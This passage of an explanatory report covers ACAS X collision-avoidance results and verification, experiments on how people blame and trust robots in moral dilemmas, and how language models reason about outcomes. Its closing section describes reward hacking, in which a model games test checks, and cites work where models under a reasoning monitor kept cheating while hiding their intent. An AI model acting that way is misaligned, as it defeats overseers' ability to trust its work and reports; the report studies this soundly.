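The designers required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The final version fell slightly short because it strengthened its initial advice 6% more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advice that should be safe and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a stronger manoeuvre and then weakens it.

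### Results against TCAS II

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated it from millions of simulated encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. They tested both systems on the same encounters, with the same models of sensor noise and pilot response.

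For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without any system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. Some of these are conflicts that the system fails to resolve. The system's advice causes the others, between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. The advice causes about 16 near collisions with TCAS and 8 with ACAS X, which is still more than half of the ACAS X total.

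Analysts usually give these induced near collisions more attention, which is consistent with Ross's ranking of duties. The published list of costs, however, has only one entry for near collisions, induced or not. A different table might have led to fewer near collisions in total but more induced ones, and it would have scored better under this cost function. The designers did not face that choice here because induced and other near collisions both decreased.

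To compare advisories, the team replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports. SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025) summarises the results of later studies that tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

| Source | Safety gain over TCAS II | Reduction in advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% lower collision risk | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues, after tuning | 59% lower collision risk | 50% or 59% (the paper gives both) |
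| FAA studies, in SKYbrary | 20% | 65% |
| European study, in SKYbrary | 16% to 24% if pilots follow the advice, about 47% if one does not | About 60% |

The safety gain is much smaller in the later studies than in the early ones, so 20% is a better estimate of the standardised system's gain than 59%. The European result suggests that the probabilistic model helps most when someone behaves unexpectedly, as happened at Überlingen.

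The recorded encounters favour ACAS X in one respect. Engineers had collected them because TCAS had issued an advisory, so they are good for finding advisories that ACAS X would omit but not new ones it would add. Simulated encounters can make a system look good if they resemble the model used to optimise it. The team also used a European model as a further check.

Aircraft approaching parallel runways fly close together but normally stay on their own approach paths. Because the 2012 version of ACAS X did not model this procedure, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS in these encounters. The designers responded by adding a separate table, ACAS Xo, which pilots can apply to a chosen aircraft while the general table covers all others.

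The FAA chose twelve types of encounter for a flight test planned for August 2013, which was meant to check the equipment and validate the simulations. A few scripted flights can reveal a display that fails or an alert that comes too late, but they cannot measure the risk of a rare event.

### What formal verification found

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines run 13, a development version of the system. No system can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre. The paper therefore uses equations of motion to define a safe region for each advisory. It proves that no near collision occurs if the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the advice.

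They then compared these regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points they examined in the table. Assuming pilots took three seconds to react, the advice was either safe or impossible to improve at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice fell outside the safe region although a safe alternative was available.

In one of these cases, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both had continued, the climbing aircraft would have been well above the other by the time they passed. The table advised "Do not climb". A pilot who levelled off immediately would have come within 67 feet vertically of the other aircraft about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve that part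 of the system.

In another case, the table gave no advisory when an aircraft was 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally, descending at 3,000 feet a minute. If the lower aircraft climbed for one second before an advisory came, even an immediate descent would not prevent a near collision.

The 2.3% is a share of table entries, not of flights, so an encounter that almost never happens counts as much as a common one. The proof also assumed that an advisory stays in force forever, while ACAS X can correct it a second later. Many of the 15 billion cases might therefore end safely. In other ways, the check is less demanding than real flight. It assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the sensors are perfect, and it covers only the points stored in the table, although ACAS X also calculates scores between those points.

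Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers three ways to use the safe regions. The optimisation could give unsafe advice a penalty large enough to rule it out, the aircraft could adjust the scores in flight, or a final check could replace unsafe advice. The last option would make ACAS X a mixed design that applies a filter after the ranking.

Later proofs removed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. It identifies conditions under which a pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the other pilot does within set limits on acceleration. These proofs do not show that the table will recommend that manoeuvre.

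### Same state, same advice

A lookup table is predictable in that the same entry always gives the same advice. Engineers can check its advice for any state in advance, which they could not do with a machine that learns in use. But the state includes the previous advice and depends on noisy measurements, so two encounters that look identical from the ground may lead to different entries.

The table also doesn't include the reasons for its advice. It may list an expected cost of 20 for descending and 24 for climbing, but each number is an average over a huge range of possible futures. To understand the advice, the designers fixed most of the variables and plotted how the advice changes with altitude and time. One plot showed that ACAS X does not alert when two level aircraft are 500 feet apart, while TCAS does. To explain a single decision, they could calculate separate expected costs for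 near collisions, advisories and reversals, as in reward decomposition. TCAS advice is easier to trace to a particular rule, but the system's many interacting rules are also hard to understand.

The problem is worse when a neural network replaces the table. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, each with nearly 90 million states. The tables take up several gigabytes, a lot for a small aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with the tables.

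| What the table advises | Share of states in which the network agrees |
|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | 92% to 99% |
| A turn to the left or right | 57% to 70% |

An average over all states would hide this weakness, because most states need no manoeuvre. A network's disagreement with the table is not always dangerous, since the network might choose a strong left turn where the table has a weak one. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed series of decisions and found that such a system could fail. Like the table, a fixed network is predictable in that it gives the same output for the same input, but a small change in the input can produce the wrong advice.

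Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table into a binary decision diagram instead. The diagram applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and merges branches that lead to the same results. It reproduces the table's advice exactly, and a computer can check it for violations of a stated property. But it stores only the winning advice, not the costs. The compressed system is therefore easier to verify, but explaining why one turn was chosen over another requires the original table.

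### Certification and use in 2026

The versions of ACAS X differ in who acts on the advice. ACAS Xa advises an airline pilot, who still flies the aircraft. On uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu can either guide a remote pilot or send commands to an autopilot.

| Version | Purpose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa and Xo | Vertical advice to pilots of airliners, with special handling of procedures such as parallel approaches | FAA approval standard since 2020; no commercial product certified by about March |
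| ACAS Xu | Vertical and horizontal manoeuvres for larger uncrewed aircraft | FAA approval standard signed in February |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Technical standard still in draft in March |

An approval standard sets out what equipment must do, but each product still needs certification. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022. Eighteen months later, Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that nobody had applied to certify ACAS Xa equipment and that European rules did not yet allow its use. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators have since acted to permit it, but The Air Current reported in about March 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version. The favourable results for ACAS Xa therefore come from simulations and tests, not from airline service.

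For uncrewed aircraft, an FAA status report (2026) lists the February approval standard that covers ACAS Xu. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes tests around a California airport in which a system based on ACAS X gave alerts and guidance to remote pilots. Vigilant Aerospace flight-tested software that uses ACAS X algorithms and can pass avoidance commands to an autopilot (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system*). For helicopters, EUROCAE invited comments on a draft standard in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

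When a pilot is in control, better advice from the rule can prevent collisions only if the pilot follows it. The Air Current reports that, according to the FAA in 2025, only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. An autopilot would follow the advice at once, including bad advice that a pilot might have rejected after looking out of the window.

TCAS and ACAS Xa also have a fixed altitude limit of 1,000 feet, below which they issue traffic alerts but no instructions to climb or descend. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, D.C. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact but no manoeuvre advice, and ACAS Xa would have given none either. In a simulation, a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter alerted its crew 73 seconds before the collision.

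The limit was set when the equipment could not tell an aircraft in flight from one waiting on the ground. It was reasonable then, but better sensors have weakened the case for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended requiring ACAS X on aircraft that now carry TCAS, and a bill described in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) would have the FAA study whether to lower the limit. Lowering it would not be simple, because an aircraft close to landing may be unable to climb fast enough, and a descent could be fatal.

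### Harms that are harder to measure

An outcome-based rule suits aircraft collision avoidance unusually well. Engineers agree on what counts as a near collision and can measure it in feet. They also have years of radar recordings and an older system to use as a benchmark. A collision is bad for everyone in both aircraft, so the rule doesn't have to weigh some people's lives against others', as a self-driving car's planner may.

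Even in aircraft collision avoidance, the designers could not directly measure whether pilots would trust the advice. They counted reversals and unnecessary advisories instead, examined hundreds of individual encounters and changed the penalties in the decision rule when experts objected. The designers of a care robot that reminds someone to take medicine could similarly count repeated reminders as a sign of annoyance, replay recorded days with new penalties and ask carers to review the results.

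However, the care robot would have no equivalent of the risk ratio. When Holland's team made ACAS X less disruptive, they could check after each round that it had not become more dangerous. The robot's designers could do a partial check by counting missed doses, but they would have no agreed scale for weighing each missed dose prevented against a loss of privacy or independence. A robot could become steadily more acceptable to carers while making the person it looks after less independent, and none of the counts would show this.

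Exhaustive checking can be applied to other machines only where designers can state the limit precisely. For aircraft, equations of motion define which positions are safe. The designers of a medication robot could search a table of its decisions for every state in which it gives a second dose too soon, but they could not search for disrespectful reminders in the same way, because no equation defines when a reminder becomes disrespectful.

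## Experiments on explanation and trust with human participants

An explanation of one decision is more useful if it helps people predict the next. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* describes a program intended to provide such explanations. It evaluates a robot's plan by utilitarianism, deontology or a principle of doing no harm. When a user asks why the robot did one thing rather than another, the program builds a second plan that includes that alternative, evaluates both plans by the chosen principle and reports the difference. If the alternative cannot satisfy the principle, the program still builds the plan to show what is wrong with it.

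### Predicting a robot from one explanation

The study's participants read the trolley problem, then a robot's judgement of what the man at the lever may do. Each person saw one of six explanations. They did not question the program themselves. The researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty.

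| Principle | Explanation | Added in the contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | He may pull the lever, because that is not inherently bad | He may also do nothing, because that is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | He may pull the lever, because saving five lives is better than saving one | He may not do nothing, because saving one life is worse than saving five |
| Do no harm | He may not pull the lever, because he would cause one death | He may do nothing, because he would not cause the five deaths |

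The participants then read a new dilemma in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements: that pushing is ethical, that refraining is, that both are, or that neither is. The study therefore tested prediction as well as understanding, but only for one new decision, which closely resembled the old one.

People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than the other groups did. The comparison with deontology is the most informative because both the utilitarian and the deontological robot had permitted pulling the lever. Participants must therefore have used the robot's reason, and not just its verdict, to predict its judgment in the bridge case.

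The contrastive versions had no statistically significant advantage. The researchers suggest that people may supply the missing comparison themselves. In one of the two strongest trends (p = 0.07), people who read the contrastive deontological explanation were more inclined to predict, wrongly, that the robot would reject both options, although they had read that doing nothing was permissible.

Every participant got an explanation, so the study cannot show how much an explanation improves people's predictions. The utilitarian version was also easy to apply, because both dilemmas set five lives against one. The hole robot would have been a harder test, because a small change in probability can change its choice.

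### Blame for a robot in a coal mine

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, asked a different question: whether people judge a robot's decision as they would a person's. In two online experiments with 316 people, a train with failed brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, quote these results from the 2015 work:

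| Decision | Share calling it morally wrong | Average blame (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

The wrongness judgements fit Dignum's summary of this experiment, but the blame scores do not, since people blamed the robot 11 points more for acting than for doing nothing. This gap was 48 points for the human, and people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing.

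Three larger experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants, showed that the difference is fragile. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings of the agent to the story. The table shows how much more people blamed the agent for acting than for doing nothing, so a negative number means they blamed inaction more.

| Experiment | Human | Mechanical-looking robot |
|---|---|---|
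| First, neutral wording | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Third, with a picture | 17.7 | −5.1 |

The second experiment failed to replicate the first, and the result of the third was statistically borderline. In the first experiment, the difference between human and robot disappeared when the story described the agent as directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. The difference also depended on how the agent was drawn, since people blamed a humanoid robot, and a stationary computer called an "AI", much as they blamed a person. The tolerance for sacrifice may therefore not extend to a medical program or anything else people think of as an AI rather than a machine with wheels and levers.

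The way the one miner dies also affects people's judgments. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others. About 36% called diverting the train wrong and 16% called doing nothing wrong, with no difference between the human and the robot. This fits the objection that a machine should not use one person to save others. The researchers caution that their new wording also emphasized the lives saved more.

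The basic pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that Japanese and American participants both blamed robots more for failing to intervene, though the groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents.

### Everyday dilemmas and a robotic head

*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) used more ordinary situations as well as a dilemma about redirecting a train, which few robots will ever face. Thirty students talked to Immanuel, a robotic head that told them about dilemmas its "colleagues" had faced. An experimenter sitting behind the student secretly controlled the head. Each student heard what the robot in each story had decided and rated how much blame that robot deserved.

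| Dilemma | Option counted as utilitarian | Median blame | Median blame for the alternative | Students who preferred the utilitarian option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elderly man will not exercise | Lie that the robot will be scrapped if he refuses | 35 | 10 | 16 of 30 |
| A child wants to see a film that the parent has forbidden | Allow it | 80 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| A cashier gives €10 too much change | Donate it to an orphanage | 70 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
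| The runaway train | Save the four miners | 30 | 50 | 24 of 30 |

Only the film and shopping dilemmas produced clear differences in blame. Wächter and Lindner then added up the median blame scores for three imaginary robots. The total was 215 for a utilitarian robot, 60 for a deontological one, and either 40 or 65 for one that ranked values such as conformity and tradition, depending on how it settled close conflicts. They concluded that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

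This conclusion depends heavily on what the utilitarian robot counts. In the film dilemma, it counts the child's pleasure but not the parent's loss of trust. In the shopping dilemma, it donates the money because there are more people in an orphanage than at a checkout, even though the cashier has to make up the loss. A robot that gave these harms more weight might forbid the film and return the money, in which case its total would fall to 65. The students' most common objection to keeping the money, that it would harm the cashier, was also about consequences.

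The comparison also favors the value-based robot, because Wächter and Lindner derived its ranking of values from the same blame ratings that they used to score it. The results are still a useful warning for designers, because these students disapproved of a robot that broke an agreement or took money to make more people happy, and a utility function that ignores such acts will produce decisions that people resent.

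### Innocent victims and the number of lives

Another weakness of trolley problems is that the utilitarian choice is to act and the alternative is to do nothing, so people who criticise a robot for doing nothing may simply dislike inaction. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) removed the option of doing nothing in *Innocence over utilitarianism*. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and everyone ends up in the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the two boaters or the fisherman.

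The Finnish-led team ran seven experiments with 3,752 people in total, plus an open survey on the website of Finland's public broadcaster. In the first experiment, 216 people rated their approval on a seven-point scale. They gave the robot 1.01 points more for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two drunk boaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The standardised effect sizes (the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers) were 0.60 for the robot and 0.17 for the lifeguard. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

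About 19,000 people answered each of the survey's questions, all of them about the robot:

| Cause of the crash | Acceptability of saving the fisherman | Acceptability of saving the two boaters | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk boaters | 6.32 | 2.94 | 1.89 in favour of the fisherman |
| Engine failure | 4.93 | 5.10 | 0.09 in favour of the boaters |

When nobody was to blame, saving two people instead of one barely mattered to these respondents. However, they had chosen to take part, and they all saw the drunk version first, which may have influenced their answers to the other version.

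Later experiments separated the effect of fault from the effect of numbers by varying who was drunk. 912 English-speaking participants rated saving the guilty party 2.32 points less acceptable than saving the innocent one, averaged over the human and robot lifeguards. They rated the robot lower than the human in one case, finding it 0.69 points less acceptable for a robot to save a drunk fisherman and leave two innocent people to drown. A Czech replication with 811 people found a gap of 0.76 points.

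In the last experiment, with 915 people, both parties were equally at fault or equally innocent. Participants now preferred saving two people to saving one. They rated robot lifeguards 0.49 points lower than human lifeguards for saving only one person, but rated them similarly for saving two. In the pooled data, fault had a larger effect than the number of people saved (1.22 against 0.94).

An outcome-based rule can accommodate this preference. If the lifeguard robot gives a guilty person a weight of 1 and an innocent one a weight above 2, it saves the fisherman. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a similar term for responsibility. Establishing the facts is harder, because a robot at the scene would have only seconds to find out who was drunk, while readers of a story are told.

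Sundvall and colleagues also found that the robot's description affected judgments, but their results do not match those from the coal-mine scenario. Their participants judged a human-like android that could think for itself more harshly than a floating drone that only followed its program. In the coal-mine scenario, people had treated the humanoid robot much like a person and singled out the mechanical one. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like humans when they attribute more agency to them. This fits the coal-mine results better than those of Sundvall and colleagues, and nobody has yet explained the discrepancy.

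### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Participants in the boat studies were spectators, but with a self-driving car, people may also be at risk themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred a car that protects its passengers for themselves.

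This is a problem even for a designer who cares only about reducing harm, because the better rule could do less good if fewer people choose it. As an invented example, suppose a harm-minimising car would prevent 30 of every 100 injuries if everyone drove one, and a car that favours its passengers would prevent 25. If 40% of drivers would buy the first and 60% the second, and the benefit grows in proportion to sales, the first prevents 12 injuries and the second 15.

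A later worldwide survey supports the first half of the finding. Sundvall and colleagues cite it as showing that people prefer cars to save the most lives in an unavoidable accident, even if this harms the passengers. This preference does not show that they would pay for such a car. Answers about an imaginary purchase are also weak evidence of what people would buy, because a real buyer considers price, convenience and the car's overall safety record, and will probably never face the dilemma.

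### Expecting calculation and distrusting it

A machine can also give moral advice and leave the decision to a person. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted an artificial adviser less than a human one who gave the same advice. Digital Journal reports that participants had more trust in advisers who kept to moral rules than in those who maximised outcomes, whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and especially when the dilemma involved direct harm. Even people who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future.

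Participants also thought an AI was more likely than a human to give utilitarian advice, and the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust AI less for this reason. This seems at first to contradict the coal-mine experiments, in which people seemed to want the robot to make the sacrifice.

Part of the conflict comes from the word "expect", which can mean predicting that a machine will do something or demanding that it should. People may predict that a salesman will exaggerate and trust him less for that reason. Myers and Everett's participants made a prediction about advisers, while Malle's team measured whether people thought a robot had done wrong. Someone can believe without contradiction that machines calculate, that a repair robot should divert the train, and that a calculating adviser is a poor guide to their own life.

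The same action can also increase both blame and trust. In the first of the three experiments with drawings, people blamed the human repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, yet they gave higher combined ratings for trustworthiness, reliability, intelligence and popularity to agents who diverted it. These results might therefore lead a designer who wants to avoid blame and one who wants to earn trust to opposite conclusions.

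These distinctions do not resolve all of the conflict. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2021 trolley experiment by Starr and colleagues in which people considered a robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the utilitarian option. Myers and Everett also asked about trust in advisers but got conflicting results. The type of dilemma may explain the difference, since Myers and Everett's effect was strongest for direct harm. Testing this would require the same participants to rate the same adviser on several types of dilemma.

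The adviser's manner may also matter. According to PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. When the stakes were low, they tended to trust the warm one more. Crediting a chatbot with moral agency differs from trusting its advice, so the high-stakes result qualifies Myers and Everett's finding without refuting it.

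Some distrust of machines has nothing to do with their decision rule. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion across nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and warfare. It arose partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. A hospital that replaced a robot's utilities with strict duties could still face this objection.

The evidence closest to the case of a care robot is a 2022 study that Sundvall and colleagues summarise. People judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but when the robot refused, they judged it at least as favourably as a human nurse. This gives some support to Baum and colleagues' prediction about lost trust, although leaving a patient is a different kind of decision from medicating one by force.

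### What hypothetical dilemmas leave out

These stories remove the main difficulty in applying an outcome-based rule, which is predicting outcomes. Participants learn that four miners will certainly die unless the train changes track. A real machine would have only estimates, and most of its decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, would involve small risks.

Participants' answers also do not fully support the label "utilitarian". In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues report four experiments and conclude that approving of sacrificing one person to save several does not reflect equal concern for everyone. The *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that a person's answer can match a philosophical theory even if they gave it for some other reason. So people who want a robot to divert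 a train may not want it to maximise welfare when it handles their shopping.

In the experiments with drawings, between 23% and 36% of participants explained that a machine was not a proper target for blame. Many of them set the blame scale to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame rating but does not show that they approved of its decision.

### Approval, safety and moral correctness

Approval is weak evidence of safety, because the stories assume that the machine is competent. Most readers would probably approve of the hole robot's rule, but they couldn't learn from a description of it how often the robot failed when two people were at risk. People can also object to something safe, so the engineers' surprise at ACAS X's delayed advisories was not evidence that the advisories were unsafe.

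Approval also does not show that a decision was morally right. One of the boat experiments, with 446 people, varied the social status of a single drunk boater. Participants' approval of saving the innocent fisherman was 0.43 points higher when the boater's status was high rather than low. Hardly anyone would defend social status as a reason to leave someone in the water, but a robot trained to maximise approval could learn to use it.

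Approval also varies between countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected judgements of three sacrificial dilemmas from 70,000 people. The general pattern was the same everywhere, but people were more likely to reject a sacrifice in societies where they are more cautious about alienating existing friends and partners. Refusing to sacrifice someone may signal loyalty in those societies, which could also help explain why people distrust an adviser who readily recommends a sacrifice, but a reputation for loyalty does not make the refusal correct.

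A moral relativist might accept that the right decision differs between countries, but it is much harder to accept that the right decision depends on how a story is worded. In the coal mine story, blame changed when the train was described as going "toward the single miner", although the facts stayed the same.

People's acceptance of a machine affects how much good it does, for example when pilots ignore collision warnings. To measure acceptance of a robot, a hospital would need to record what patients do as well as what they say. It could tell some patients that the robot may leave one emergency to be available for others, tell other patients that it always stays, and compare how often each group calls for help.

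## Language models that reason about outcomes

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can produce a fluent argument for saving the most lives without working out how many lives each option would save, so a reader can't assume that the argument reflects a calculation, as JEREMY's itemised sum does.

### Calculating, training and talking

Outcomes can enter a machine's decisions in three ways, which leave different things for an inspector to check.

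| Machine | Role of outcomes | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Program that computes expected utility | It scores the predicted results of each option, then chooses | The utilities, the probabilities and the total |
| Model trained by rewards for outcomes | Rewards shaped its behaviour during training | The reward rule and the model's behaviour |
| Model that talks about outcomes | Its text mentions consequences | The text, which may not give the real cause of the choice |

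Only the program that computes expected utility contains an explicit sum. The rescue planner in *Moral Rebel Agents* is a simple case without probabilities. A user assigns it one victim, and it may divert to others on the way. It scores each situation as

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Picking up a victim five moves away along a safe route is therefore worth 50 − 5 = 45. One flaw is that the planner scores the situation immediately after the pickup, so if the delay later causes the assigned victim to die, the sum doesn't include that death.

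The researchers ran several versions on 1,000 simulated scenarios. When hazard zones added no extra time, an agent that combined this formula with a rule against entering them completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues. Another version, which also checked before each diversion that it could still reach the assigned victim in time, completed 81.1%. It also rescued more people overall, 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36.

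Training a model with rewards does not put such a formula in it. For example, a company might reward a coding model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled as the value of passing a test.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, rewarded a small language model for choosing and reasoning as a utilitarian would, and did the same for deontology in a separate run. On dilemmas that were not in the training set, the model's alignment with the chosen theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference does not show that utilitarianism is easier to learn, because the scale compares the model's agreement with three theories, and the deontological answers probably overlapped more with those of the third, virtue ethics. Another language model had labelled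 which answers were utilitarian, so the reward did not measure anyone's welfare.

A designer can train a language model on choices calculated from an explicit utility formula, but nobody can read the formula in the trained model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that calculates utility-maximising choices in an economic game and uses them as training examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

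*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that calls the model and runs its tools. The harness could compute expected utility and use the model only to estimate probabilities. An inspector could then see which probability decided the choice, though not how the model produced it.

### Reasons before and after a decision

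*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models write when they have to choose which of two groups to save. It uses 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one group. The groups have one to five members and vary in age, gender, fitness and social status.

After reading about 100 answers, the researchers listed 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally. Another language model then sorted the reasons in all the answers. Its labels had an F1 score of 0.82 against human labels on a sample, where 1 means perfect agreement.

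The models answered in two formats, either reasoning step by step before deciding or deciding first and then explaining the decision.

| Measure | Reasoning first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of the reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Deontological share of the reasons | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Saving the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

In the study by Samway and colleagues, the reasons models gave before a decision were split almost evenly, on average, between deontological and consequentialist, though the paper summarises them as mostly deontological. The reasons were more deontological when both choices would save the same number of people. In five of six pairs, the model trained to deliberate leaned more towards consequentialist reasons than the comparable ordinary model.

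When the models reasoned first, they gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. The share of consequentialist reasons is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's choices save the most lives. This is partly because of how the reasons were classified. Treating everyone equally counted as a deontological reason, but if every life has equal value, it is also a reason to save five people instead of one. Models that gave this reason more often tended to save the larger group.

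Reasons the models gave before deciding matched their decisions more closely than explanations they gave afterwards, which is the most useful finding for faithful explanation. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first may rely on associations from its training, such as those between social status and worth, and then construct a consequentialist justification, which would not be a faithful explanation of the decision.

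This finding supports asking for reasons first, but it does not show that those reasons are faithful. It is a correlation across models, and the two formats led to different decisions, so the researchers did not compare two explanations of the same decision. They also cite evidence that models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write.

A stronger test is to change one fact and check whether the new decision fits the explanation. If a model's explanation for saving a doctor and a child is that two lives outweigh one, it should make the same choice when a homeless person replaces the doctor. A different choice would show that the explanation was incomplete.

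### Consistency under rewording

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves within a single moral theory. They wrote four scenarios: lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death, dividing a library budget, choosing between two hospital programmes and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each scenario, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express.

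Three small open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, each answered all 36 prompts, for a total of 108 answers. The researchers used Google's Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements, then looked for conflicts between each model's three answers for the same scenario and theory.

| Theory | Conflicting pairs, out of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 | 25% |
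| Utilitarianism | 7 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 | 8% |

These totals come from the paper's figures for each scenario, which do not match its printed averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics. The highest rate it reports is 78%, for the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

The rates probably overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. One deontological prompt included the argument that lying to the mother breaks a duty to tell the truth, and another included the argument that telling her the truth breaks a duty to protect her. Both ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct, so the models were responding to opposite arguments.

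The utilitarian prompts about the library also gave different facts. In one, money for rural branches greatly increased welfare, while in another an even split reduced total library use. A utilitarian should change the recommendation when the expected results change. The researchers also collected only one answer per prompt, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation.

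Even so, the study points to a practical problem for predictability. Real users push for the answer they want, and someone who knows that a model has adopted utilitarian reasoning still cannot predict how it will respond to a particular framing. An engineer can calculate that the hole robot changes its choice at p = 0.8, but nobody can list all the wordings that would make a language model change its answer.

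Moving the calculation into a harness would only partly solve this. The choice will still reverse if a more urgent phrasing of the question moves the model's estimate of p across 0.8. The harness could ask for the estimate in several wordings and refer the decision to a person when the answers fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Exploiting a measured outcome

Reward hacking becomes possible when the reward measures something other than what the designers want. Suppose they want correct programs and give a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers passes 95% of the time without solving the problem. Training then favours cheating because it earns a higher average reward.

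Designers can add a penalty for cheating. If a checker catches a share d of the cheats and each one caught loses c points, cheating earns 0.95 − dc. Honest work earns more only if dc is above 0.35, so with a penalty of 1 the checker must catch more than 35% of cheats. Penalties can also teach models to hide their cheating. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, models trained under a monitor that read their reasoning kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

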